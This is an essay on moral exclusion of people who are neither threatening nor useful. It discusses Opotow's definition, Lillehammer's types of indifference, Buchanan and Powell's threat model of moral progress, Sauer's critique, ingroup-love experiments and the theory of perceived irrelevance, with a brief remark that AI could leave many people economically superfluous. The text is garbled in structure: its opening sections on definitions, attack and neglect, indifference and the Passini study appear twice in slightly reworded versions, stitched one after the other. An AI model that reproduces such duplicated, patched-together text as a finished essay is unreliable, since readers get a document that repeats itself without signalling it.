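# Moral exclusion of people who are neither threatening nor useful

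## Moral exclusion and the two ways it can happen

Social psychologists use the term "moral exclusion" for treating people as outside the boundary within which moral rules and fairness apply. The familiar examples are enemies in war and persecuted minorities, whom somebody powerful feared or claimed to fear. When the powerful neither fear nor need a group of people, nobody has a reason to attack them, but nobody has a reason to keep them fed either.

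Discussions of moral exclusion usually start from the social psychologist Susan Opotow's definition in *Moral exclusion and injustice* (1990), an article that introduced a journal issue on the subject. Opotow says moral exclusion occurs when people place an individual or a group beyond the line inside which moral values and considerations of fairness apply. They then see the excluded as "nonentities, expendable, or undeserving", and see harming or exploiting them as acceptable, even just. She meant the definition to be broad, ranging from discrimination at the mild end to genocide.

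Her three terms differ in meaning. Calling people undeserving means having judged them, while calling them expendable allows that they may have had some use, though not enough to be worth saving. People seen as nonentities have not been judged at all. None of the terms requires that a person be dangerous, so the definition allows for people to be excluded without being feared.

Psychologists also call this boundary the scope of justice. A review of the research, *Justice seems not to be for all*, lists three separate judgments that go into drawing it: whether considerations of fairness apply to a group, whether the group should get a share of the community's resources, and whether one would make sacrifices for its well-being. A person could accept the first, in the sense of never cheating or beating a stranger, but reject the other two and let the stranger go hungry.

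*Distinguishing Two Meanings of Moral Exclusion* (Olson, Cheung and colleagues, 2011) separates two senses in which researchers have used the term "moral exclusion". In the first, people believe that moral principles do not apply to someone, so the question of fairness never comes up. In the second, they withhold good treatment that they give to others and think this is morally right, even though outside observers disagree. A manufacturer who empties waste into a river without a thought for the village downstream is an example of the first. The second includes an official who stops relief payments to the unemployed because he believes, as a moral principle, that idleness should have consequences.

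Olson and colleagues ran two experiments and found evidence compatible with both meanings, as well as preliminary signs that different causes of exclusion lead to different meanings. The distinction matters in practice because one can argue with the official, for example by showing him that the unemployed looked for work and found none, whereas the manufacturer offers no moral reason to rebut and may be moved only by self-interest. A milder attitude than the manufacturer's appears in ordinary workplaces. *Justice seems not to be for all* describes a 1990 study by Brockner of how employees react when their firm lays off other people. Employees cared about the fairness of the procedure when the victims were close to them or like them, and cared less when they were not, which does not require that they disliked those victims.

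### Attack and neglect

People experience moral exclusion through how others treat them, and this treatment takes two main forms. In hostile exclusion, people attack the excluded, drive them out, lock them up or kill them. In neglect, people harm the excluded by failing to notice them, help them or provide for them, but do not aim to injure them. So an army that keeps food out of a besieged town is not neglecting the inhabitants, even if it never fires a shot, because it intends them to go hungry.

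Peace psychologists draw a similar distinction between direct and structural violence. Direct violence is quick and physical, and it is usually clear who did it and to whom. Structural violence is the slow damage that poverty or repression does through institutions, often without an identifiable culprit. *Political Violence as Moral Exclusion*, an article that joins this research to feminist theory, takes from Opotow's later work the claim that moral exclusion serves to justify both kinds of violence. Neglect overlaps with structural violence but is narrower, since structural violence also includes exploitation, and exploiters need the people they exploit. Neglect and structural violence both often lack a clear culprit, which is bad for the victims because people judge direct violence by what the attacker intended and seldom see a wrong where nobody seems to have intended anything.

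Indifference is the attitude of giving another person's welfare no weight, positive or negative. The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer, in *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference*, points out that people can stop being indifferent through either affection or hostility. Someone who hates his neighbour still cares how the neighbour is doing, because he wants him to do badly. Lillehammer also distinguishes people who never notice another's pain from those who notice it and feel nothing.

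He uses "indifference" more broadly than this, applying it also to patterns of behaviour and the workings of institutions. That is reasonable English, but it obscures a useful distinction between attitude and conduct. If "indifference" refers only to the attitude and "neglect" only to the conduct, it is clear that either can occur without the other.

Neglect without indifference is common. Lillehammer's own examples include citizens who agree that they have a duty to help the needy but never show any sign of doing it. Some of them presumably care a little but are busy or expect someone else to act, so the needy still go without. Indifference without neglect is also easy to find. A clerk in a pension office may pay thousands of pensions on time because the rules require it, without giving one pensioner a thought. An indifferent person can even carry out hostile exclusion, because whether exclusion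 is hostile depends on what is done to the people excluded. An engineer who sends in the police to clear villages from a valley he wants to flood for a dam may bear the villagers no ill will.

The same conduct can also come from different attitudes. *Who Is My Neighbour?* discusses the parable of the good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite (a temple assistant) pass a man whom robbers have left for dead. They may have been too lazy to care, which Lillehammer calls apathetic indifference, or in such a hurry that they took no notice of him (blinkered indifference). They may also have ignored him because he belonged to another community, as a way of marking its difference from their own (exclusionary indifference), or thought people of his sort unworthy of concern (negating indifference).

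Only negating indifference requires denying the injured man's moral standing, and even that falls short of hostility. Racists who call people "vermin" can go further and treat their existence as undesirable, and Lillehammer notes that aversion naturally goes with that view. The hurried priest, by contrast, might agree if asked that the injured man had every claim on his help. So moral exclusion can cause neglect, but neglect can also happen without it, and the injured man is no better off when it does.

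Lillehammer distinguishes real indifference from inattention by asking what would change the behaviour, though he doubts that the answer always settles the matter. A man who ignores his neighbour's sadness might respond if she complained, or only if she asked him for help, or only if she paid him. If he would respond only to payment, he may care about the money and not about her, but this isn't certain, since psychiatrists are also paid to attend to people and may still care about them. The example shows why it helps to have leverage, which is the power to win better treatment by withholding something needed or by threatening harm. People who have it can make an indifferent person attend to them, while people without it depend on others responding to their complaints.

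There is some evidence that indifference and hostility can occur separately, and that moral exclusion accompanies both. In *Subtle Prejudice and Conformism*, Passini (2017) asked Italians whether parliamentary bills affecting particular social groups, including a bill to eliminate "Gypsy camps", were fair or unfair, or whether they were indifferent to them. Across two studies, the indifferent respondents were much like the bills' open supporters in subtle prejudice, submission to authority and attitudes of moral exclusion, but the two groups differed in overt hostility.

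The evidence is modest. For the first study, Passini recruited 190 respondents online, more than half of them university students. Some who ticked "indifferent" may also have been hiding an approval they knew to be unpopular, in which case their answers reflected tact rather than indifference.

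## Moral exclusion and the two ways it can happen

Social psychologists use the term "moral exclusion" for treating people as outside the boundary within which moral rules and fairness apply. The familiar examples are enemies in war and persecuted minorities, whom somebody powerful feared or claimed to fear. People whom the powerful neither fear nor need give nobody a reason to attack them, but also no reason to keep them fed.

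The usual starting point is a definition by the social psychologist Susan Opotow in *Moral exclusion and injustice* (1990), an article that introduced a journal issue on the subject. In her definition, moral exclusion occurs when people place an individual or group outside the boundary within which they apply moral values and considerations of fairness. They then see the excluded as "nonentities, expendable, or undeserving", and see harming or exploiting them as acceptable or even just. Opotow meant the definition to be broad, and it covers harms ranging in severity from discrimination to genocide.

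Her three terms mean different things. Someone who calls people undeserving has judged them. Someone who calls them expendable concedes that they may have had some use, though not enough to be worth saving. People seen as nonentities have not been judged at all. None of the terms requires that the person be dangerous, so the definition allows for exclusion without fear.

Psychologists also call this boundary the scope of justice. A review of the research, *Justice seems not to be for all*, lists three separate judgments involved in drawing it: whether considerations of fairness apply to a group, whether the group should get a share of the community's resources, and whether one would make sacrifices for its well-being. A person could accept that fairness applies to a stranger, in the sense of never cheating or beating him, and still refuse to share or sacrifice anything, even if the stranger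 goes hungry.

*Distinguishing Two Meanings of Moral Exclusion* (Olson, Cheung and colleagues, 2011) separates two senses in which researchers have used the term "moral exclusion." In the first, people believe that moral principles do not apply to someone, so they never consider whether they are treating that person fairly. In the second, they withhold good treatment that they give to others and believe they are morally right to do so, even though outside observers disagree. A manufacturer who empties waste into a river without a thought for the village downstream excludes the villagers in the first sense. An official who stops relief payments to the unemployed because he thinks idleness should be penalized excludes them in the second sense, because he is applying a moral principle, though harshly.

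Olson and colleagues ran two experiments and found evidence compatible with both meanings. They also found preliminary signs that different causes of exclusion lead to different meanings. One can argue with the official, for instance by showing him that the unemployed looked for work and found none. The manufacturer has no moral reason to rebut, and self-interest may be all that moves him. A milder attitude than the manufacturer's appears in ordinary workplaces. *Justice seems not to be for all* describes a 1990 study by Brockner of how employees react when their firm lays off other people. They cared more about the fairness of the procedure when the victims were close to them or like them, though they need not have disliked the others.

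### Attack and neglect

Whatever the excluders think or feel, the excluded experience moral exclusion through how they are treated, which takes two main forms. In hostile exclusion, people attack the excluded, drive them out, lock them up or kill them. In neglect, people harm the excluded by failing to notice them, help them or provide for them, without aiming to injure them. An army that keeps food carts out of a besieged town is therefore not neglecting the inhabitants, even if it never fires a shot, because it intends them to go hungry.

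Peace psychologists draw a similar line between direct and structural violence. Direct violence is quick and physical, and it is usually clear who did it and to whom. Structural violence is the slow damage that poverty or repression does through institutions, often with no identifiable culprit. *Political Violence as Moral Exclusion*, an article that joins this research to feminist theory, adopts the claim from Opotow's later work that moral exclusion serves to justify both. Neglect overlaps with structural violence but is narrower, since structural violence also includes exploitation, where somebody needs the victims. Neglect and structural violence both often lack a clear culprit, which makes the harm harder to recognize. People often judge direct violence by what the attacker intended, and when nobody seems to have intended anything, they seldom see that the victims have been wronged.

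Indifference, by contrast, is the attitude of giving another's welfare no weight, for good or ill. In *The Nature and Ethics of Indifference*, the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer points out that a person can stop being indifferent through either affection or hostility. Someone who hates his neighbour still cares how the neighbour is doing, because he wants him to do badly. Lillehammer also distinguishes people who never notice another's pain from people who notice it and feel nothing.

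He also applies the word "indifference" to patterns of behaviour and the workings of institutions. That is reasonable English, but it blurs the useful distinction between attitude and conduct. Using "indifference" only for the attitude and "neglect" only for the conduct makes it clear that either can occur without the other.

People often neglect others without being indifferent to them. Lillehammer's examples include citizens who agree that they have a duty to help the needy but never show any sign of doing it. Some of them presumably care a little, but they are busy or expect someone else to act, so the needy go without. Indifference without neglect is also easy to find. A clerk in a pension office may pay thousands of pensions on time because she is following a rule, without giving one pensioner a thought. An indifferent person can even carry out hostile exclusion. An engineer who wants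 to flood a valley for a dam, and sends in the police to clear its villages, may bear the villagers no ill will, but the exclusion is still hostile because of what he does to them.

The same conduct can also come from different attitudes. In *Who Is My Neighbour?*, Lillehammer discusses the parable of the good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite (a temple assistant) pass a man whom robbers have left for dead. They may have been too lazy to care, which he calls apathetic indifference, or in too much of a hurry to take any notice of him (blinkered indifference). They may have ignored him to mark the difference between his community and their own (exclusionary indifference). Or they may have thought people of his sort unworthy of concern (negating indifference).

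Only negating indifference requires denying the injured man's moral standing, and even that falls short of hostility. Racists who call people "vermin" can go further and treat those people's existence as undesirable, and Lillehammer notes that aversion or hostility naturally accompanies this view. The hurried priest, by contrast, might agree, if asked, that the injured man had every claim on his help. Moral exclusion can therefore cause neglect, but neglect can also happen without it, and the injured man is no better off if the priest who overlooked him had sound principles.

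To tell indifference from inattention, Lillehammer looks at what would change a person's behaviour, though he doubts that this always settles the matter. A man who ignores his neighbour's sadness might respond if she complained, or only if she asked him for help, or only if she paid him. If only payment works, he may care about the money and not about her, although a psychiatrist who expects to be paid may still care about patients. People with leverage, the power to win better treatment by withholding something needed or by threatening harm, can make an indifferent person attend to them. People without it have to rely on complaints, which may not be enough.

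There is some evidence that indifference and hostility are distinct in real populations and that moral exclusion occurs with both. In *Subtle Prejudice and Conformism*, Passini (2017) asked Italians whether parliamentary bills affecting particular social groups, including one to eliminate "Gypsy camps", were fair or unfair, or whether they were indifferent. Across two studies, indifferent respondents were similar to open supporters of the bills in subtle prejudice, submission to authority and attitudes of moral exclusion, but differed from them in overt hostility. The evidence is modest, since the first study had 190 respondents, recruited online, and more than half were university students. Some people who answered "indifferent" may also have been hiding approval that they knew was unpopular.

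### Harmless and of no use

People whose work nobody wants are especially vulnerable to neglect. In *Five Faces of Oppression*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2014) distinguishes exploitation, in which one group steadily gains from another's labour, from marginalization. Marginal people are those "the system of labor cannot or will not use". Her American examples include old people, young Black and Latino people who cannot find a first job, many disabled people, and American Indians on reservations. Young thought marginalization was perhaps the most dangerous form of oppression because it expels a whole category of people from useful participation in social life, exposing them to severe deprivation and potentially extermination.

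Being economically superfluous is a stricter condition than being marginal in her sense. It means providing nothing that those who control production need, whether as a worker, taxpayer, soldier or customer. Many marginal people still provide something, such as a pensioner who buys groceries or an unemployed twenty-year-old who could serve as a soldier. Economically superfluous people may also still be dangerous, since they can riot.

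Usefulness and danger are therefore separate, and *Justice seems not to be for all* lists low usefulness and perceived threat as separate proposed causes of exclusion. The table below shows how they combine, from the point of view of a shopkeeper who has a little power on his own street.

| | Useful to the shopkeeper | Useless to the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening | A supplier who could open a rival shop across the road | A shoplifter |
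| Harmless | A regular customer | **An old man who sits on the bench opposite and never buys anything (the case in question)** |

The shopkeeper has reason to handle the supplier carefully, be pleasant to the customer and call the police about the thief. The old man gives him no reason to do anything. Irrelevance means that those who hold power see a person as neither helping nor hindering their goals. Because it depends on how they see him, the old man can stop being irrelevant without doing anything new. If the shopkeeper decides that the old man puts customers off, the old man becomes a nuisance to him, and he may ask the council to take away the bench.

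Evidence about people in the old man's position is hard to find. *Justice seems not to be for all* cites an experiment that Opotow published in 1993 as evidence that usefulness affects exclusion. Participants read about a species of beetle and said how people should treat it. Some read that the beetle pollinated plants and acted as a natural insecticide, benefits worth $1 billion a year. Others read that it killed crops and ate stored grain, at a cost of $1 billion a year. Participants extended fairness to the helpful beetle and were less willing to protect the harmful one. But the harmful beetle was both useless and a threat, and neither text described a beetle that did no good and no harm, so the comparison cannot show whether uselessness alone would have made participants less willing to protect it.

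Being useful may not guarantee fair treatment. In the experiment in *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status*, participants were less likely to tell self-serving lies to people who had gained status through virtue than to people who had gained it through dominance or competence. Competence is the closest of these to usefulness, and dominance is the closest to threat, but the experiment was about status and didn't directly test usefulness or threat.

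According to the threat account, exclusion is an evolved response to signs of danger from outsiders. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell have developed this account into a model of moral progress. It predicts that where those signs are missing, hostility should fade and leave room for inclusive morality, which gives standing to people outside one's own group whether or not they can cooperate or retaliate. *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* argues, however, that an end to hostility is not enough to produce inclusive morality. AI has made the fate of harmless and unneeded people a practical question, because systems able to do most paid work could leave a large part of the population without an economic role. If machines also took over policing and fighting, those people might pose little threat to the elite, the few who control a society's main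 productive and coercive resources.

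## What the threat account says about harmless people

Some conservative writers argue that evolution limits how far people can extend moral concern. In their view, morality developed because it helped small bands of hunter-gatherers cooperate and compete with other bands, so concern for outsiders goes against human nature and will not last. Buchanan and Powell developed their version of the threat account in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* as a reply to this argument. They agree that early conditions often favoured groups that excluded outsiders, but they deny that people exclude outsiders in every environment.

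The model starts with the water flea. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they are developing. Armour slows a flea and uses energy, so one that grew it in safe water would do worse than one that did not. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic, meaning that an organism uses signs from its surroundings to develop in whichever way suits them.

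Buchanan and Powell propose that people who grow up among signs that outsiders are dangerous tend to develop a morality that leaves outsiders out. The relevant signs are those that, in the distant past, reliably accompanied four dangers: outsiders who attacked, exploited, competed for resources or spread disease. Exclusion also has a disadvantage, since a group that distrusts its neighbours loses chances to trade with them, marry them or fight alongside them. The model therefore predicts weaker exclusion where people grow up seeing few signs of danger, or where the gains from cooperation outweigh the danger they see.

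Buchanan and Powell first compare this mechanism to a toggle switch, then suggest that a dial may be a better comparison, because a morality can be more or less inclusive, and inclusive in some respects but not others. People also differ from fleas because they learn about danger from one another. A child can grow up afraid of people she has never met, which spares her from learning through harm if they are dangerous but leaves her with a false belief if they are not.

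People are probably more likely to mistake harmless strangers for dangerous ones than the reverse. Among early humans, taking a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be fatal, while the opposite mistake meant only a missed opportunity. Buchanan and Powell therefore expect natural selection to have left people too ready to see danger, even in harmless groups. They cite work by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie on how people who see one member of another group behave violently come to expect violence from the whole group, but do not generalize in this way from good behaviour.

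Three hypotheses follow from the model. H1 is that inclusive morality is a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of early human life. H2 is that gains in inclusion can erode if those conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. H3 is that ordinary cognitive biases and bad ways of spreading information can lead people to believe this when it is false, especially if powerful people have an interest in spreading the belief.

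The supporting evidence comes from several fields. For example, xenophobia tends to rise in severe economic downturns, and psychologists have found a strong correlation across cultures between infectious disease and bias towards one's own group. Much of this evidence is correlational, and Buchanan and Powell think that safety and inclusion help cause each other. They also allow that a culture can lag behind its circumstances, and think the honour culture of the American South has done so. All this makes the model hard to refute, because if a safe society goes on excluding people, a defender can reply that the society wrongly believes it is in danger, that its morality has not caught up, or that some further condition for inclusion is missing.

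### Safety without inclusion

Buchanan and Powell explain exclusion as a defence against danger, but they write that a fall in threat does not automatically lead to deep forms of inclusion. This leaves room in their model for indifference, which a critic could otherwise object that it lacks. They expect that, for most of the human past, self-interest governed how a group treated neighbours it did not fear. A band might have dealt fairly with the people over the hill because it wanted their flint, and lost interest in them once it found flint of its own.

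They also think that favouritism towards one's own group has deeper evolutionary roots than hostility towards others, and varies less with culture and circumstance. Favouritism can do serious harm without any hostility. If every employer in a town hires only friends and relatives, a newcomer with neither will stay out of work, even if everybody likes him.

Buchanan and Powell refer to indifference most directly when they discuss experiments that Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran with the ultimatum game. One player offers a stranger part of a sum of money, and the stranger decides in advance which offers to refuse. If he refuses the offer, neither player gets anything. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. Buchanan and Powell explain that markets let people see one another as partners, and that without markets people fear strangers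 at worst and disregard them at best. However, the game is weak evidence of concern for the powerless, because the stranger can punish a low offer by refusing it.

They argue that for inclusive morality to develop, people in a safe environment also need incentives to cooperate with strangers, along with cultural changes such as better communications and improved moral reasoning. In their account of the campaign against slavery in Britain, abolitionists also had to weaken the racism that supported slavery and overcome the complacency of people who were not deeply racist but looked away.

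Buchanan and Powell's model covers indifference, but they leave it undeveloped. They place moralities on a single scale from exclusive to inclusive, so a society that attacks its neighbours falls on the same side as one that ignores them. They explain in detail what pushes a society towards the exclusive end, but they offer only a list of helpful conditions and some historical examples to explain how a society that already feels safe comes to care about outsiders it had disregarded.

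The model includes no cue for irrelevance, a gap that a separate theory of perceived irrelevance tries to fill. All three hypotheses trace exclusion to harsh conditions or to a belief in them. None covers a rich and secure society in which the powerful stop caring about some people because they no longer need them. Buchanan and Powell treat markets as the main incentive for cooperating with strangers. Markets work by making strangers valuable to one another, so that incentive does little for a person with nothing to sell and no money to spend.

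Uselessness enters the model only as a kind of threat. Buchanan and Powell count "social parasites", people who take from a group without contributing, among the dangers that early humans faced. They use this idea to help explain the eugenics movements of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many of whose supporters wanted to stop people with supposedly bad genes from having children. Eugenicists warned of "useless eaters" and calculated how much wealth future generations of "defectives" would absorb. Some predicted that society would sink into primitive scarcity. The cost of supporting these people was enough to make them seem a threat, even if they did nothing dangerous. This explains hostility to dependent people better than it explains neglect. Someone who receives nothing takes nothing from the group, so he should seem threatening only when somebody proposes to support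 him.

### The inclusivist anomaly

In another part of the book, Buchanan and Powell argue that standard evolutionary explanations cannot account for how inclusive some modern moralities have become. Those explanations make moral standing depend on strategic capacities, the abilities to contribute to cooperation or to disrupt it. Yet many people now grant moral standing to beings that can do neither, including harmless people with nothing to offer. Buchanan and Powell call this the inclusivist anomaly.

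Severely disabled people are one of their main examples. Many countries spend a lot to uphold the legal rights of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, even under economic strain. Animals are another example. Many countries have outlawed blood sports, and some lawmakers have banned all research on great apes, although the public pays to enforce such laws and gets nothing material in return. Early human groups depended on animals for food, hides and labour, so a group that gave animals moral standing would have been at a serious disadvantage. It is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured giving them that standing.

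The anomaly counts against a pure usefulness account, in which people protect only those who can benefit or harm them, a view Buchanan has also criticized in his work on reciprocity. If that account were right, protection would not extend to those who are neither useful nor dangerous, but in these cases it has. Buchanan and Powell consider a reply they find in the work of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, that inclusive morality may itself be prudent because technology is giving the poor and oppressed new means of violent retaliation. They answer that this cannot explain concern for animals. They also doubt that it is true of people, since the harm from ignoring the world's poorest falls mostly on the poorest themselves, and the link from exploitation to terrorism is too uncertain to give rich countries a selfish reason to include everyone.

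That last answer is uncomfortable because if rich countries can ignore the world's poorest people with little harm to themselves, those people already lack leverage and depend heavily on the conscience of the rich.

The anomaly shows that people can get protection without being useful, but usefulness may still affect how much they get. Disabled people often have parents and siblings who vote and pay taxes, and any voter may become disabled, so self-interest could explain part of the spending. Animals are a cleaner test because no voter expects to become one. But they get little protection, and some of the protections Buchanan and Powell cite are efforts to reduce their pain and fear during slaughter.

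Buchanan and Powell themselves raise a similar objection, that rich countries spend only a minuscule share of national income on relieving global poverty. They reply that people follow virtually every moral rule imperfectly, including the rule against lying, and that this does not make the rules empty ideals. This is a good defence of the claim that inclusive morality exists, but it is less reassuring to hungry people who need others to act on that morality.

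Buchanan and Powell explain the anomaly by appealing to what they call open-ended normativity, the capacity to reflect on moral rules, revise them and act on the revised rules, even when doing so reduces one's chances of surviving and reproducing. In their account, unneeded people are protected largely because other people are willing to reason about morality and build institutions based on their conclusions. Buchanan and Powell admit that they cannot yet explain well when this capacity is likely to be effective.

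### Revulsion or lack of concern

In *Butchering Benevolence*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer (2019) thinks that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to the pessimists, because if inclusive morality is a luxury good, it will be out of reach in the poor and violent places that need it most. This objection has less force for a rich society that no longer needs some of its members, because such a society would have the resources to include them. Sauer also disputes the causes of exclusion, arguing that it results less from a lack of empathy than from "revulsion and aggression" towards other groups, and this bears directly on harmless people.

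Sauer's example is the oppression of women in India. He argues that it stems mainly from powerful men going along with harsh norms that rest on disgust, such as the stigma attached to menstruation, and having the power to enforce them. In his view, the main problem is not that these men fail to care about women or place them outside the moral community. If most exclusion is like this, people who arouse neither disgust nor anger should be fairly safe.

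This idea has some appeal. What disgusts people varies greatly between cultures and can change quickly, so it may be easier to talk people out of revulsion than to make them love strangers. Sauer adds that growing sympathy played hardly any role in ending discrimination against gay people, Jews and interracial couples, but he gives little evidence for this.

But all these groups provoked strong feelings in others, so they cannot show how often people are excluded without provoking any. The Indian case is a particularly poor guide to the fate of unneeded people, because the men who uphold those norms depend on women's work. Sauer also cites findings that point the other way. People can feel concern for one identifiable victim but much less for two, and when they cannot help everyone, they are less likely to believe that they can help anyone. He uses global poverty to illustrate how weakly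 empathy moves people. Most people who give nothing to famine relief probably feel no disgust for the hungry.

Removing disgust also helps unneeded people less than stigmatized ones. Once a family stops thinking of a menstruating woman as unclean, it has no reason to keep her out of shared rooms, and being let in may be most of what she wanted from them. A destitute old man needs food, and someone still has to provide it even if nobody finds him disgusting.

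Sauer's other proposal is to rely on institutions that produce good results without good motives. His main example is the market, in which a baker feeds strangers because they pay him. He adds that democracy obliges ambitious politicians to serve the majority to some extent. Both institutions help many people, but their help goes to those who can pay or whose votes count. However, Sauer notes that people in market societies also tend to make the fairest offers in the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, so habits learned in trade may carry over to people with nothing to trade.

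### Favouring one's own group without harming others

The social psychologist Marilynn Brewer's distinction between "ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" helps with this dispute. She argued that ingroup love, the wish to help one's own group, grows out of good feelings about that group, while outgroup hate grows out of bad feelings about another. People can therefore have the first without the second, and outsiders can lose out even when nobody dislikes them. Brewer thought this arrangement was unstable, and Buchanan and Powell cite her warning that only a fine line separates a lack of trust from active distrust.

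Outside the laboratory the two motives are hard to tell apart, since a soldier may be fighting to protect his comrades or to hurt the enemy. An older experimental game had the same problem. Each member of a team received some money and could keep it or pay it into a pool that benefited their own team and took money from the other team, so a payment could come from either motive. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation*, added a second pool that benefited the player's team just as much but didn't affect the other team. Contributions to the harmful pool were about 30% in the old game and about 6% in the new one.

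The game may have made aggression look pointless. Some evolutionary theorists think that cooperation within groups and aggression between them developed together, because attacking outsiders brought in resources. In *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, Mifune (2022) therefore told some players that the money the other team lost would go to their own team, changing only the description of the game and not its payoffs. This description did not increase aggression in two experiments with 176 Japanese students in total. In the first, students started with 600 yen and on average kept 397, put 148 into the peaceful pool and 55 into the harmful one.

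These students do not seem to have been indifferent to the other team. Both pools helped a player's own team equally, so an indifferent player had no reason to prefer either. On average, the students put nearly three times as much into the peaceful pool, which suggests a mild preference for leaving strangers unharmed, though acting on it required no sacrifice.

People seem to favour their own group more when sharing out benefits than when sharing out harms. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* reviews earlier studies in which participants divided something unpleasant, such as bursts of noise, between arbitrary groups and rarely favoured their own. Favouritism may also depend on expecting something back. In *Parochial altruism*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2016) reviewed laboratory experiments and found no support for the idea that people cooperate unconditionally with their own group.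 If they are right, group membership alone may not protect a member who has nothing to give in return.

Arbitrary groups have no history with each other, so Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with 395 fans of four German football clubs, and then with 1,550 students who supported different political parties. They added a version in which players could help their own team alone or, at no extra cost, help both teams. Harm was more common than in the earlier experiments, with 23% of the fans choosing the harmful pool when a peaceful one was available. The bitterness of the rivalry did not affect this share, but it did affect how often fans refused to help the other team. Among fans who faced their club's great rivals, 60% chose to help their own team alone.

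The political study gave a similar result. When students faced supporters of the NPD, a far-right party they saw as morally opposed to them, about half of those who contributed chose to do harm. In the helping version, 85% of those who contributed refused to help the NPD supporters for free.

Many people avoid injuring even opponents they despise, but are much readier to deny them help. Some of these refusals are hostility rather than neglect. Helping the rivals was free, so an indifferent player had no reason to avoid it, and Weisel and Böhm classify the refusal as outgroup hate. Refusals became more common as enmity grew, so people whom nobody hates should have a better chance of getting help that costs nothing.

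Help that costs something is a different matter, as a formula from Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, makes clear. They describe a person's preferences as

u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is the payoff of a member of her group, and xₒ is the payoff of an outsider. The numbers α and γ are the weights she gives to the other two. Suppose she can give up £1 so that an outsider gets £100. If γ is 0.05, his gain is worth £5 to her, so she pays. If γ is zero, she keeps her pound, though she would not spend a penny to hurt him either. If γ is −0.05, she would pay up to £5 to make him lose £100.

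Böhm and colleagues call the case where γ is zero "outgroup neglect", although it is an attitude and so closer to indifference than to neglect. They define favouring one's own group separately, as having a γ lower than α, so a person can favour her own group and still care about outsiders. She will put her group first whenever the two compete, but may help outsiders when doing so requires little sacrifice.

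Five studies measured such preferences in 1,121 participants from groups whose conflicts ranged from mild to violent. Participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group and then, with nothing at stake for themselves, between a member of their group and an outsider. In about half of the observations, they treated the insider and the outsider roughly equally. In another 43%, they put the insider first and gave the outsider little weight. All other patterns, including active hostility to the outsider, made up about 6%.

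Favouritism also varied with the outgroup, which the researchers had not expected. This fits poorly with the idea that a person's upbringing sets one attitude towards all outsiders, though Buchanan and Powell allow for learned beliefs about particular groups.

To keep the procedure short, Böhm and colleagues did not ask participants to choose between their own money and an outsider's, since one can usually infer that choice from their other choices. In 37% of the observations, participants gave even an insider's money little weight against their own, so an outsider who depended on their goodwill could expect no more.

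## Irrelevance as a cause of exclusion

In *The stigma of perceived irrelevance*, the social psychologists Neel and Lassetter (2019) propose a theory of the irrelevance that Buchanan and Powell's model leaves out. They start from research on groups, such as older adults and Black women, that often meet with indifference and inattention rather than open prejudice. They call this treatment interpersonal invisibility and try to explain who becomes invisible, to whom, and with what consequences.

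On their account, everybody has some goals that are nearly always active, such as staying safe, and others that matter only briefly, such as finding a seat on a train. People look out for anyone who could help or obstruct these goals, judging by whatever cues they have, including facial expressions and stereotypes about race or age. They take a friendly interest in someone who seems likely to help. If someone seems likely to get in the way, they watch him, dislike him and may act against him. They pay little attention to someone who seems likely to do neither, and feel little about him.

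Neel and Lassetter count both hostility and inattention as stigma, since either way the perceiver treats the person as having little value. But they argue that the two differ in origin, form and effect. Threat-based stigma starts from a belief that someone obstructs a goal and leads to negative emotion and discrimination, while invisibility starts from a belief that the person is irrelevant to the goal and leads to indifference. They say less about how the effects differ for the target, which later researchers have studied by asking people who feel invisible.

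*Sexual Orientation Disclosure and Strategic Navigation of Interpersonal Invisibility* (Schwartzman and Neel, 2025) gives an example in which two students treat the same Asian classmate differently because they have different goals. A White student competing for an academic award believes the stereotype that Asian students do well in class, so he sees her as a rival, watches her grades and refuses to share his notes. Another White student, who is competing for an athletic award, believes the stereotype that Asian people are not athletic, so he ignores her.

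On this theory, a person is irrelevant only to particular people, for particular purposes, at particular times, although Neel and Lassetter think that some people are irrelevant more often than others. A retired miner may matter a great deal to his grandchildren but not at all to the minister who sets his pension, and the pension depends on the minister's goals.

### Help and hindrance as separate judgments

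The theory works only if people judge help and hindrance separately. If they used a single scale from harmful to helpful, a shopkeeper could rate a useful supplier who is also a possible rival the same as an old man on a bench who neither helps nor hinders him, even though he watches the supplier and ignores the old man.

*The relevance appraisal matrix* (Lassetter, Hehman and Neel, 2021) models relevance on two dimensions, opportunity and threat, each tied to a particular goal. Better-known research on stereotypes sorts groups by warmth and competence, which describe the group and leave out what the perceiver wants. Le Forestier, Lassetter and Neel (2026) tested whether the model also describes how people see their own groups, in two studies with 463 and 285 participants. How much opportunity people saw in a group did not predict how much threat they saw in it, and both judgments changed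 with the goal. People mostly rated their own groups high on opportunity and low on threat.

These results support the theory's account of how people judge others, but they do not show how people treat someone who scores low on both dimensions. People are also unlikely to find such a person in their own groups.

### Who goes unnoticed

The experiment closest to the theory's central claim predates it. In *The Invisible Man*, Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues (2014) had White participants think about looking for someone, from a coworker to a romantic partner, and gave a control group no such goal. Participants then watched a video of two teams passing a ball and counted one team's passes. Halfway through, either a Black or a White man walked across the scene. The more intimate the goal, the less likely participants were to notice the Black man. The researchers had reasoned that people see some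 racial groups as more relevant than others, depending on what they are looking for.

When researchers repeated the experiment in three studies of heterosexual White women, participants again noticed the White man more often than the Black man, but the goal made no difference. This is a problem for Neel and Lassetter's theory because it best explains the effect of the goal, whereas many other theories could explain why White people notice a White man more readily.

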